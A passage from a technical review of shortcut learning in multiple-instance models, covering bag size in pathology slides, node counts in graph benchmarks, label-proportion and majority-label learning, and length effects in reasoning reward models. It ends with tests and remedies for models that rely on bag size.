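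The loss of tumour also explains why training on restricted selections did not help on CAMELYON-16. Many training bags labelled as cancer no longer contained any tumour, so their labels were wrong.

A routine cleaning step can have a similar effect. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of tissue, the AUC was 0.920, compared with 0.976 for the same number of tiles chosen at random. For distinguishing two types of lung cancer, even choosing neighbouring tiles lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The evidence for tumour type may be spread throughout the tissue, but these bags also came from a smaller pool of tiles, so the comparison between tasks is not exact.

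### Do models read the number of tiles?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a trained slide model uses tile count itself. Such a test would need a collection of slides in which tile count predicts the label, and would have to change the count while keeping the mix of tissue the same.

*Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) tested whether models can recognise a brain disease from tissue that reacts to it but lacks the visible lesion. For broad categories of tissue, a baseline that used only the logarithm of the tile count came within about two percentage points of the best encoder's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class). For glioma type and metastasis origin, the baseline was at or near chance, while the encoders did better than chance. Tile count was therefore an available shortcut for the broad task, but the baseline does not show that the image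 models used it. Tile count may also have tracked differences in staining or scanning.

*PC-MIL* (Ahmed, Rasineni and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained model on smaller bags, but the tissue content changed too. The attention model learned from whole prostate slides, on which its balanced accuracy was 99.46%. On square regions of 64 tiles, this fell to 63.09%. However, with a threshold that detected 98% of the cancerous regions, the model correctly classified 89.42% of the others as cancer-free. It could therefore still rank the regions fairly well, but its usual threshold no longer suited them. In the paper's examples, the model labelled too much of the slide as cancerous. A rule that treats large bags as cancerous would instead have missed cancer in such small regions.

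Some of the HIPPO results clearly depend on tile content. Adding one tumour tile turned healthy slides positive, and count cannot explain this because one tile barely changes the size of a bag of thousands. In another experiment, on high-risk melanoma slides, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues copied every tile containing tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, up to 100 times, and the predicted risk fell by 20.8%. Attention pooling gives the same result when every tile in a bag is duplicated, so the risk fell because these tiles made up a larger share of the bag, not because their absolute number rose.

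Yuan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can classify slides without relying on tile count. When they randomly dropped half of the tiles in CAMELYON-16, the AUC fell only from 0.992 to 0.984. The AUC alone is weak evidence, because halving every slide's tile count leaves the slides in the same order of size, so a model that used only size would keep its AUC. Balanced accuracy is more informative because it uses a fixed threshold, and it fell only from 0.900 to 0.894. A rule such as "cancer if there are more than 5,000 tiles" would have changed its answer for every slide with between 5,000 and 10,000 tiles.

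With 128 scattered tiles per slide, nearly all bags have the same size, and the model still separated macrometastases from healthy slides with an AUC of 0.994. It could evidently find large metastases without using tile count. But if tile count does not predict the label in CAMELYON-16, training did not reward using it, and a model trained on a collection where tile count does predict the label could behave differently.

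## The same failure in graphs, label proportions and scored reasoning

Researchers have rarely tested how well tile count alone predicts slide labels, but a comparable test exists for graphs. A graph is a set of *nodes* joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds in a molecule or people joined by replies in an online discussion. In graph classification, each graph has one label. A graph network passes information between neighbouring nodes and then pools all the nodes into one summary, much as a slide model pools tiles. The number of nodes corresponds to bag size.

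### What node counts predict

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, compared five graph networks with baselines that ignore the links between nodes, using nine benchmarks. On the five social-network benchmarks, the baseline transforms each node's features, adds up the results and classifies the sum. In one experiment every node had the same feature, the number 1, so the sum depended only on how many nodes the graph had. This was in effect a size-only baseline, although Errica and colleagues don't call it that.

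*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested a baseline that instead uses the average number of links per node. The table gives accuracies as percentages. The last column shows the accuracy of Errica and colleagues' best graph network when all nodes had the same feature.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Node count only | Average links only | Best graph network |
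|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 50 | 72.1 | 58.3 | 87.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 50 | 50.7 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 33 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 47.2 |

On REDDIT-BINARY, where each graph is a discussion thread, predicting from node count alone achieves about 60% of the best network's improvement over guessing. On IMDB-BINARY, node count does no better than guessing, but the average number of links per node does as well as any of the networks. A benchmark may therefore have shortcuts even when a size-only baseline scores at chance, because some other simple number may predict the label.

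It is unclear whether a model that used thread size would be making a mistake, because nobody has stated a rule connecting the people in a thread to its label.

On three chemical benchmarks (D&D, PROTEINS and NCI1), the baseline counts the nodes of each type. On a fourth, ENZYMES, the nodes have additional features, and the baseline works as it does on the social-network benchmarks. Both versions use sum pooling and ignore the links. The baseline scored higher than all five networks on every chemical benchmark except NCI1. It reached 78.4% on D&D, against 76.6% for the best network, 75.8% against 73.7% on PROTEINS, and 65.2% against 59.6% on ENZYMES. The leads on D&D and PROTEINS are smaller than the variation between test folds. Li and colleagues also found no advantage for graph networks on these two, but their best network led by 12 points on ENZYMES. The links clearly matter on NCI1,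 where GIN, the sum-pooling network of Xu and colleagues, reached 80.0% and the baseline 69.8%. Even a very large version of the baseline could fit only about 67% of the NCI1 training labels, while GIN could fit nearly all of them.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. In nine benchmarks, the label's correlation with the number of nodes or links was mostly above 0.2 and often above 0.4. They then generated graphs in which they could control such correlations. When the average number of links predicted the label, GIN and the simple baseline both improved as the correlation rose. When only clustering (how often two neighbours of a node are themselves linked) predicted the label, GIN improved and the baseline stayed at chance. GIN can evidently use either statistic, so we can't tell from its accuracy on a benchmark which one it used.

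By their count, about half of 16 benchmarks barely separate graph networks from simple baselines. That count partly depends on the measure. On a benchmark of compounds tested against HIV, the baseline is 96.5% accurate because almost every compound is inactive. When Li and colleagues used AUC instead of accuracy, this benchmark did separate the methods.

### Summaries without a graph network

Cai (2018), in *A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification*, had already matched the best methods of the time with a simple summary of each graph. Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Label Alignment*, took the same approach with 48 numbers per graph, including node count, link count and measures of clustering. On REDDIT-BINARY, standard classifiers using only these numbers reached 89.0%, compared with 72.3% for the best of four graph networks.

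The gap is misleading because those networks pool by averaging, which Xu and colleagues had already found works badly on Reddit graphs whose nodes have no features. When Errica and colleagues gave each node its number of links as a feature, GIN reached 89.9%. The 48 numbers therefore do only about as well as a suitable graph network.

Akula and colleagues also report that simple summaries predict which benchmarks graph networks do well on. Across 19 benchmarks, the accuracy achieved with the summaries has a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy of a standard graph network. However, the benchmarks have between 2 and 100 classes, and having more classes lowers both accuracies. On the 12 two-class benchmarks, their published figures give a correlation of 0.76, which falls to 0.39 without AIDS, a benchmark on which nearly every method is almost perfect.

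Their *Twins* data remove the simple cues. Each graph appears under both labels, with the same links and the same number of nodes of each kind. The kinds are assigned to nodes at random under one label and according to the nodes' positions in the graph under the other. Five graph models scored between 43% and 50% on the two-class versions. Each dataset has only 1,000 graphs, so the low scores could reflect a shortage of data as well as a limit of pooling.

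Classifiers using the simple summaries scored about 25% on Twins, below the 50% expected by chance with two balanced classes, although Akula and colleagues describe the result as near chance. The classifiers were systematically wrong, probably because a test graph's twin was usually in the training data with the opposite label.

### Graphs larger than those in training

A model that relies on node count is likely to fail on graphs of a new size, but other models can fail on them too. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes work on graphs whose local structure changes with their size. For example, if any two nodes are linked with probability 0.1, a node has about 5 neighbours in a graph of 50 nodes and about 50 in a graph of 500. A network trained on the small graphs has never processed a neighbourhood that large, even if it ignores the total number of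 nodes.

*GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Performance fell by only about 2% when the task was to label single nodes by community. In a second task, counting the triangles in a whole graph, GIN worked well at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs, while two models with more global components kept their performance. Summing over nodes is appropriate for a counting task, but a sum over 625 nodes is about five times as large as a sum over 125, and training does not determine how GIN's final layers should respond to it.

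Graph networks don't always fail this way. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), networks with a suitable design, training set and penalty on their weights had no higher error on graphs of 1,024 nodes than on graphs of 64. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) found that adding 1% of artificial graphs, on average twice the usual size, lowered test error when training and test sizes were far apart. Shifting the training data heavily towards large graphs made the model worse on small ones.

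### Right proportions, wrong instances

In *learning from label proportions*, each bag comes with the share of its instances that are positive, and the aim is to label the individual instances. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of infection rates published by county. Such a label fixes the number of positive instances in the bag. In a bag of ten, a share of 30% means exactly three, whereas a positive label under the standard rule means only that there is at least one.

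Shukla and colleagues train a model to give high probability to the known number of positives in a bag. Suppose it gives three instances probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of being positive. If we treat the instances as independent, the chance of no positives is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, and the chances of exactly one, two and three are 0.398, 0.092 and 0.006. If the bag's label is one third, meaning one positive, the loss is −ln 0.398, or 0.92, and training adjusts the probabilities to reduce it. Adding instances one at a time gives these chances without listing every combination, so the method is practical for large bags.

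A model has to count to predict the label, but it can count the wrong thing. Suppose three slides have ten tiles each, with two, three and four tumour tiles, and each slide happens to have as many folded healthy tiles as tumour tiles. A model that labels the folded tiles as tumour predicts the correct shares of 20%, 30% and 40%, so its loss is zero, the same as a perfect tumour detector's. Yet it misses all nine tumour tiles and wrongly flags nine healthy ones, so it labels only 12 of the 30 tiles correctly, compared with 21 if it called every tile healthy.

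Training on the exact count does penalise a model for giving every tile the same probability. If a slide is 30% tumour, giving all ten tiles a probability of 0.3 produces the correct average without distinguishing any of them. The chance of exactly three positives is then only 0.27, so the loss is 1.32. The loss falls to zero only if the model gives three tiles a probability of 1 and the rest 0, but those three need not be the tumour tiles.

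### Majority labels

A majority label contains less information than a proportion, since it names only the most common class. *Learning from Majority Label* shows how a model can predict this label correctly while misclassifying every instance. Suppose a bag contains two instances, both of class 2, and the model gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) for the three classes. The totals are (0.6, 0.8, 0.6), so the model correctly predicts class 2 for the bag. But it predicts class 1 for the first instance and class 3 for the second.

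The paper's Counting Network divides the scores that go into the softmax by a *temperature* of 0.1, which sharpens each prediction before the network adds them up. The two predictions become about (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) and (0.00, 0.10, 0.90). Class 2 now totals only 0.19, so the network misclassifies the bag and training has to correct the instance predictions.

The experiments used bags made from four image collections. In the easiest setting, the majority class made up 60% to 100% of each bag. The table gives accuracies averaged over the four collections.

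| Model | Bags | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling of embeddings | 99.8% | 60.0% |
| Attention pooling | 99.0% | 51.5% |
| Average of instance predictions | 98.3% | 68.7% |
| Counting Network, full version | 99.7% | 74.8% |

The models thus label nearly all bags correctly but still mislabel many instances. For the models that pool embeddings, part of the gap may come from applying a classifier trained on whole bags to single instances. The full Counting Network also retrains after removing instances that probably don't belong to the majority, which helps most when majorities are narrow. With majorities of at most 40%, sharpening the instance predictions raised instance accuracy from 37.7% to 44.6%, and removing instances raised it to 50.1%.

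A bag-level shortcut can produce high accuracy even on individual instances. In the easiest setting, the majority class makes up about 80% of a bag on average. Anyone with access to the bags could predict each bag's majority class and assign it to every instance. This would label about 80% of instances correctly, more than the Counting Network does, but it would get every minority instance wrong.

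### Length as bag size

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in steps, the steps form another kind of group, and checking the final answer gives the whole group one label. A *reward model* learns to score new text from such labels or from people's preferences between whole responses. An *outcome* reward model scores the whole response, while a *process* reward model scores each step.

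The number of steps in a reasoning chain can predict its label, just as the number of tiles can. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing the first error, a chain of 10 steps contains an error 18% of the time and a chain of 40 steps 55% of the time. Harder problems may also need more steps and lead to more wrong answers. A model could therefore identify many of the wrong chains by their length.

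In preference data, length can have the opposite effect. If people chose the longer response in 65% of pairs because it tended to be more complete, a model that compared only lengths would match their choices 65% of the time. It would also rank a response higher for being padded with repetition.

Summing word scores makes it easy for a reward model to learn to prefer longer responses. Reward models commonly convert the difference d between two responses' scores into a probability of preference, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If each word adds 0.01 to the sum on average, then 200 extra words add 2 points and raise the predicted preference from 50% to 88%. Averaging would remove this direct effect, but a language model processes words in order, so its representation of the last word can encode the length of the text however the scores are combined.

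*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses such sums to learn which actions are risky from recordings of undesirable behaviour, such as a car running a red light. The model gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. In training, every bag holds the same number of recorded segments, all of equal length, so the model can't use length to tell bags apart. But when the method later weights full recordings for imitation, it sums over all their actions. If the recordings differ in length, the longer ones tend to get less weight, even when their individual actions are no riskier.

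### One bad step spoils the chain

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats outcome-labelled reasoning as multiple-instance learning. Each instance is a *prefix*, meaning the question and all steps up to a given point, rather than a single step. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, and a chain is positive if any of its prefixes is. This is the standard multiple-instance rule, with a wrong final answer as the positive label.

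They first tried max pooling, which matches the rule exactly, but the model soon stopped working as a step scorer and became an outcome reward model. On 1,024 chains with wrong answers, its average error score stayed near zero for the early prefixes and rose sharply at the last one. The last prefix contains the whole chain, so scoring it correctly is enough to predict the label. This shortcut depends on position and would work even if all chains had the same length.

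Their remedy is a weighted average of the prefix scores pₜ, in which higher scores get more weight:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(p_j/\alpha)}$$

This is close to a maximum when the temperature α is small and close to a plain average when α is large. Suppose a ten-step chain goes wrong at step 4. The table compares a model that gives a score of 1 only to the last prefix with one that gives it to all seven erroneous prefixes.

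| Prefixes with a score of 1 | Max pooling | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last one only | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| The last seven | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Unlike max pooling, setting α = 1 strongly favours the second model, but it also makes a chain's score depend on its length. If the only error is in the last step and the model scores every prefix correctly, a chain of five steps scores 0.40 and a chain of 40 scores 0.07. Because the 40-step chain is wrong, training then raises the scores of its 39 correct prefixes. Jia and colleagues prove that the correct labelling is the unique best solution if α is small enough, given limits on chain length and on how much more often correct prefixes occur in wrong chains than in right ones. They used α = 1 in their main experiments because it did best on one part of their test benchmark.

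That benchmark, ProcessBench, tests whether a model can find the first error in a reasoning chain or recognise that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on wrong and on correct chains. With a seven-billion-parameter base model, the method averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative. It found the first error in 51% of the wrong chains on school-level problems. On the hardest set, it still recognised 85% of the correct chains as correct but found the first error in only 11% of the wrong ones, so its weakness there is in locating errors.

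Length also affects how the model chooses the best of several chains. Jia and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each prefix is free of errors. These probabilities aren't independent, because each prefix contains the earlier ones, so the product counts the same possible error repeatedly. Suppose the first step has a 10% chance of being wrong and all later steps are certain to be correct. Every prefix is then correct with probability 0.9, whatever its length. The product is 0.59 for a chain of five steps and 0.12 for a chain of 20, so the model would choose the shorter chain even though both are equally likely to be correct. Taking the minimum instead would give 0.9 for both.

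### Where steps differ from instances

Unlike the tiles in a bag, the steps of a proof usually can't be shuffled without making the proof invalid. A step is correct only in relation to earlier ones, which is why Jia and colleagues label prefixes. The prefixes depend heavily on one another, and this caused max pooling to fail. The last prefix summarises the whole chain, whereas no tile on a slide summarises all the others.

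The rule itself can also fail, because a chain may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, much as a slide labelled healthy may contain tumour. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues trained on chains labelled from human judgements of the steps, then replaced 20% of the correct chains with faulty ones still labelled "correct". The average ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

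Backtracking is a more basic difficulty. Under the standard rule, adding an instance can never turn a positive bag negative, but a later reasoning step can correct an earlier mistake. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting the retracted steps and scoring only the argument that remains. They present this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment. It would also require a way to recognise which steps a correction has replaced.

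## Detecting a model that counts, and preventing it

For slides, graphs and chains of reasoning alike, a good test score does not show whether a model relies on bag size. A size-only baseline, a comparison of bags of equal size and a few edits to the bags give much better evidence. These checks need only the model's outputs, so they work with any model design.

### The size-only baseline

A size-only baseline measures how much a model could gain by counting. It is a small classifier trained to predict each training bag's label from its size alone, then scored by AUC on the test bags. Size here means the number of instances that reach the model, after any tissue filter or tile cap.

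The baseline classifier should not assume that larger bags are more often positive. Suppose every positive bag has 50 instances, while half the negative bags have 10 and half have 100. Ranking by size gives an AUC of 0.5, but a decision tree with two thresholds separates the classes perfectly. Fitting the baseline within each hospital also helps, because opposite patterns at different hospitals can cancel out in the combined data.

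A baseline AUC near 0.5 means that size alone barely predicts the label in these data, though another simple statistic may still predict it, as with the IMDB-BINARY graphs. A high AUC shows only that a model could use size as a shortcut.

### Bags of equal size

In the earlier hospital example, 80% of the cancer slides and 20% of the healthy ones are large, and the rest are small. Suppose two models both have an AUC of 0.88 on these slides. Model A ranks every large slide above every small one and uses the tissue only to rank slides of the same size. Model B uses only the tissue. Splitting the pairs of cancer and healthy slides by size reveals the difference.

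| Pairs of one cancer slide and one healthy slide | Share of pairs | AUC of Model A | AUC of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer slide is larger | 64% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Same size | 32% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Cancer slide is smaller | 4% | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Model A's score on same-size pairs, 0.75, reflects what it has learned about tissue. But a model that counts and also recognises tumours well could score 0.88 on those pairs too. Pairs in which the cancer slide is the smaller one are a better test, because counting gives the wrong answer there. With 250 slides per class, these pairs come from 50 small cancer slides and 50 large healthy ones, which is enough to measure an AUC of 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.035.

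Real slides rarely have exactly the same number of tiles, so an evaluator would pair each cancer slide with a healthy one of nearly the same size. Cutting every slide down to a common size is less safe because it can remove the tumour, as BagShift showed.

A model that doesn't count can still score low on the pairs where the cancer slide is smaller, because small cancer slides may contain less tumour and large healthy slides offer more chances of a false alarm. To rule out these explanations, the evaluator has to change the size of a bag while keeping its label.

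### Editing the bags

The standard rule determines what should happen to the label after each of four edits.

| Edit | Positive bag | Negative bag | What a pass cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add background instances | Stays positive | Stays negative | A shortcut based on an item that the added instances do not include |
| Duplicate every instance | Stays positive | Stays negative | Use of proportions or extreme values |
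| Remove every witness | Becomes negative | Has no witness to remove | A requirement for more than one witness |
| Remove half the background | Stays positive | Stays negative | A shortcut based on proportions |

For example, suppose a cancer slide has one tumour tile and 79 background tiles, and a healthy slide has 50 background tiles, one of them with an ink mark. Four models classify both slides correctly:

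- The tumour detector takes the highest tile score, and only tumour tiles score high.
- The counter calls a slide cancerous if it has more than 60 tiles.
- The attention model gives a tumour tile 100 times the weight of a background tile and calls the slide cancerous if tumour gets more than half the total weight.
- The ink model calls a slide cancerous if it has no ink.

In the next table, a plus sign means "cancer" and bold type marks a violation of the rule.

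| Slide and edit | Required | Tumour detector | Counter | Attention model | Ink model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: add 100 background tiles, one with ink | + | + | + | **−** | **−** |
| Cancer: duplicate every tile | + | + | + | + | + |
| Cancer: remove the tumour tile | − | − | **+** | − | **+** |
| Cancer: remove 40 background tiles | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| Healthy: add 100 background tiles | − | − | **+** | − | − |
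| Healthy: duplicate every tile | − | − | **+** | − | − |
| Healthy: remove 25 tiles, including the inked one | − | − | − | − | **+** |

No single edit exposes all three faulty models. The counter passes both tests that enlarge the cancer slide because it had already classified that slide as positive, so each edit has to be tried on both classes. Duplication exposes only the counter, and models that pool by mean, maximum or softmax attention automatically pass the duplication test.

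Adding background tiles can also distinguish a model that counts from one that relies on extreme values. If the evaluator enlarges a healthy slide with copies of its own tiles, the prediction changes for a model that counts but not for one that takes the highest tile score. Adding different tiles may change both models' predictions, because each new tile is another chance of an extreme score. These tiles should come from the same hospital, or the edit will also change the staining.

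The witnesses can be removed only if someone has marked them. The marks may be incomplete, and the tissue around a tumour can be altered too, as the HIPPO experiments showed. Removing the same number of random background tiles from the same slide is a useful control.

Evaluators should record changes in the score as well as in the label, since a large shift in the score can leave the label unchanged. Not every shift is an error, though. If a model with noisy-OR pooling gives a slide a 20% chance of cancer, adding 100 tiles with a 0.1% chance each raises this to 28%. The rise reflects the model's small uncertainty about each new tile, even though the evaluator knows that they are all healthy.

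### Scoring the instances

If some instance labels exist, the evaluator can also check whether witnesses score higher than background. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* did this on 100 images of colon tissue. The images averaged about 220 labelled cell patches each, and an image counted as positive if at least one patch showed an epithelial cell. The paper's own model, CausalMIL, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.88, compared with 0.54 for attention pooling and 0.49 for mi-Net. Since mi-Net obeys the standard rule by design, its low score shows that obeying the rule does not guarantee finding the right instances.

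The comparison may be unfair to attention pooling, because Zhang and colleagues used its attention weights as instance scores. Some tile always gets the most attention, even on a slide without a tumour. If each bag's weights are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every negative bag contains an instance with a score of 1.

Attention maps can mislead whether they highlight relevant or irrelevant tissue. In the blue-square experiment, attention was on the tumour even though the prediction depended on the absence of blue. *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows slides that a model classified correctly with its attention on irrelevant tissue. An attention map can suggest which tiles to remove, but only removing them shows whether the prediction depends on them.

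### Taking the maximum of instance scores

The simplest remedy is to score each instance separately and use the highest score for the bag, as mi-Net and MI-SVM do. Raff and Holt recommend starting with mi-Net or CausalMIL when the standard rule holds. They compare such models to "monotonic" malware detectors, in which a file's features can count only as evidence that the file is malicious.

The maximum removes the absence shortcut because an extra instance can never lower the bag's score, but an extra instance can still raise it. A background instance with a high score has the same effect as a witness, and the highest background score tends to grow with the size of the bag. A model that relies on extreme values still has the form of the standard rule, "at least one instance scores above the threshold", but it counts the wrong instances as witnesses. MI-SVM apparently did this on Raff and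 Holt's second test.

### Correcting for bag size

Raising the threshold with bag size can keep extreme background values from causing more false alarms in larger bags. Suppose background scores are independent and standard normal, and a witness scores 3.5 on average with the same spread. The table gives the threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of clean bags.

| Bag size | Threshold | Chance that a single witness exceeds it |
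|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 | 82% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 35% |

The false-alarm rate is now the same at every size, but the model misses more witnesses in large bags. If neighbouring tiles are correlated, the threshold is also stricter than necessary, because a large slide then has fewer independent chances of an extreme score.

Bag probabilities can be corrected in a similar way. Wieler (2014), in *Multiple Instance Learning with Random Forests and Applications in Industrial Optical Inspection*, proposes a way to combine instance probabilities so that the result does not depend on bag size. He developed it for finding defects in manufactured parts and reports competitive results on a standard benchmark.

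The basic idea of such a correction is to average the evidence instead of accumulating it. Suppose half of all bags are positive whatever their size, and a positive bag contains exactly one witness. Let Lᵢ be how many times more likely the features of instance i are for a witness than for background. The odds that the bag is positive are then

$$\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i$$

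If the instances provide no evidence, every Lᵢ is 1 and the probability is 50% at any bag size. With noisy-OR and a fixed probability per instance, it would approach 100% as the bag grew. If one instance has an Lᵢ of 1,000 and the rest have 1, the probability is 99% in a bag of 10 and 67% in a bag of 1,000. One suspicious instance still counts for less in a larger bag, but size alone is no longer evidence.

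This correction is a mistake when larger bags really are positive more often, as with lymph nodes from pancreatic operations, because it discards valid evidence.

### Requiring several positive instances

Delgado proposes the *c-rule*, which calls a bag positive only if a detector flags at least c instances. If the detector wrongly flags each background instance with probability q, independently, the false-alarm rate for a clean bag of n is

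$$\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

With q = 1%, keeping this rate below 5% requires c = 2 for a bag of 10, c = 4 for 100 and c = 16 for 1,000.

The detector can miss most positive bags when witnesses are rare. Suppose a bag of 100 contains one witness, which the detector finds 99% of the time. With c = 4, the bag counts as positive only if the detector also raises about three false alarms, so it misses the bag 92% of the time. If the bag contained five witnesses, the detector would almost never miss it.

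Raising c can never lower the miss rate, because a stricter requirement cannot turn a missed bag into a detected one. Delgado's paper states that the miss rate can fall again as c rises, and this error probably affects the results, since the method uses the estimated miss rate to choose c. In one simulation, 1,040 of 1,710 bags were negative, and the c-rule labelled a median of 1,040 bags correctly, the same number as if it had called every bag negative.

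The evidence from real data is weak. On Musk 2, the c-rule beat the standard rule on the training bags, but Delgado found no significant difference on the test bags. On colon images, the c-rule had significantly higher accuracy at 12 of 50 detector thresholds and significantly lower accuracy at 4. Its balanced accuracy was never significantly higher.

The c-rule can also fail the duplication test. If the detector flags 3 of 100 instances, the bag is negative because c = 4. Duplicating the bag gives 6 flagged instances out of 200, for which c = 6, so the label becomes positive. This happens because the formula wrongly treats the copies as independent.

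### Training on bags of a fixed size

If every training bag has the same size, training cannot reward a model for counting. In *nnMIL*, Luo, Xiang and colleagues (2025) set the size of training bags to half the median number of tiles per slide and draw that many tiles at random from each larger slide. They did this because processing many slides at once is awkward when bags differ in size, not to prevent counting.

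On average, nnMIL did better than seven existing methods across 35 tasks and nearly 40,000 slides. Two of those methods also improved when Luo and colleagues trained them the same way. However, larger batches alone accounted for part of the gain, and nnMIL also varies which features the attention step uses, so the results don't show how much equal bag sizes contributed.

A model can still detect size from slides with too few tiles, because nnMIL pads them with zero vectors. Suppose the median slide has 8,000 tiles, so training bags have 4,000. A slide with 1,000 tiles then gets 3,000 zero vectors. If the attention step does not skip these and weights all vectors equally, the slide's summary vector shrinks to a quarter of its normal length, and the final layer could use that to recognise small slides.

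Once trained, nnMIL uses all the tiles of a slide, so its bags vary in size again. Averages over a large slide are then less noisy than any average from training. Training did not teach the model to count, but bag size could still affect its predictions.

Sampling can also discard the witness. Each draw leaves out half the tiles of a median slide, so a slide's only tumour tile is missing half the time. With five tumour tiles, at least one remains 97% of the time. A positive bag without a witness harms training because it rewards the model for using anything else that distinguishes cancer slides, including shortcuts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of missing rare tiles and report competitive results for small metastases.

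### CausalMIL

CausalMIL changes what the model can learn about each instance, rather than changing the training data as fixed-size sampling does. Zhang and colleagues distinguish causal factors, which determine an instance's label, from factors that the instance shares with the rest of its bag. In a picture of a handwritten 4, the strokes are causal but the colour is not. On a slide, staining would be a shared factor.

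The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each instance into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the instance from them. A linear classifier scores each instance from these numbers, and the highest-scoring instance determines the bag's label. During training, the model classifies and reconstructs only that instance. Zhang and colleagues argue that reconstructing every instance would encourage the model to store what all the instances share.

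Bag size could still affect CausalMIL's predictions, because its encoder, the part that compresses the instances, also receives a summary of the whole bag. This summary is built on a sum over the instances, so it can record how many there are. Adding background instances changes the summary and could therefore change every instance's score, including the witness's. An extra instance is guaranteed never to lower the maximum score only if instance scores do not depend on the rest of the bag. CausalMIL passed Raff and Holt's first test, but its published formulas do not guarantee that it would pass for every edit to a bag.

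Zhang and colleagues also tested CausalMIL on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. An ordinary network was right 10.5% of the time, the best specialised method 68.8% and CausalMIL 89.2%. However, their procedure flips a random 25% of the labels, so a model that ignored colour and recognised every digit would match only about 75% of the resulting labels. The 89.2% suggests that they scored CausalMIL against different labels from the other methods, so the comparison is unreliable.

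### VSA-MIL

Dhrubo and colleagues based VSA-MIL on vector symbolic architectures, which represent items as long vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The model learns a set of *concept vectors*, each standing for something that makes a bag positive. To test whether a bag contains concept c, it adds up the instance vectors and takes the dot product of c with the sum:

$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{s}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$$

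An instance equal to c contributes the squared length of c, and every other instance contributes zero on average. Each coordinate has a target size of ½, so with 512 coordinates a match contributes 512 × (½)² = 128.

A single background instance rarely contributes zero. If the coordinates are +½ or −½ at random, its contribution has a standard deviation of about 5.7. The total for 100 different background instances has a standard deviation of 57, and for 1,000 it is 179, which is more than a witness contributes. Repeated items are worse because their errors cannot cancel out, so 23 copies of one background item typically shift the result by as much as a witness, in either direction. Copies of the concept also add up. The test therefore works in small bags, but the score depends on counts. Training could reduce the problem by making the concept vectors closer to perpendicular to common background.

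The paper also describes the calculation in two other ways, which do not agree. In the main text, the model compares every instance with every concept, takes the highest value in the bag for each concept, and then takes the lowest of these values. Repeated instances don't change a maximum, so this version doesn't count. However, it requires every concept to be present, so with several concepts it is the presence-based rule instead of the standard one.

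The printed algorithm instead takes the value of the best-matching concept for each instance and then the lowest of these values over all instances. A bag would be positive only if every instance matched some concept, so one background instance could make it negative. VSA-MIL's good scores on Raff and Holt's tests, where positive bags also contain background, fit the main text much better than they fit the algorithm.

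Before comparing anything, VSA-MIL replaces each instance vector with the nearest of a few typical vectors, between 3 and 10 on the older benchmarks. This limits the extreme-value shortcut, because even a very large bag then contains only these few vectors. However, it may also replace a rare witness with a typical background vector, which removes the witness from the bag.

### Causal adjustment for slides

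Three methods for slides aim at confounders such as staining, which can affect a slide's appearance and also be associated with its label. IBMIL, by Lin and colleagues, uses a formula called back-door adjustment:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{i}P(Y\mid X,c_i)\,P(c_i)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of label Y if someone could set the slide's content X without changing its context. Each cᵢ is one possible context, such as a stain colour. Suppose slides with ambiguous tissue are cancerous 80% of the time if they are pink and 20% of the time if they are purple. An ordinary model would give an ambiguous pink slide an 80% chance of cancer. If the two stains are equally common, the adjusted chance is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% for either colour.

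In practice nobody has a list of all the confounders, so the three methods approximate them by clustering:

- IBMIL clusters the summaries of whole slides.
- CaMIL, by Chen, Sun and Zhao, in *CaMIL*, clusters tile features and uses front-door adjustment, a formula that does not require the confounder itself.
- ICMIL, by Li, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance causal multiple instance learning for whole slide image classification*, also clusters tile features but adds the cluster information to each tile before pooling.

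The paper on ICMIL concedes that its clusters are only stand-ins for confounders and may include tissue that shows disease.

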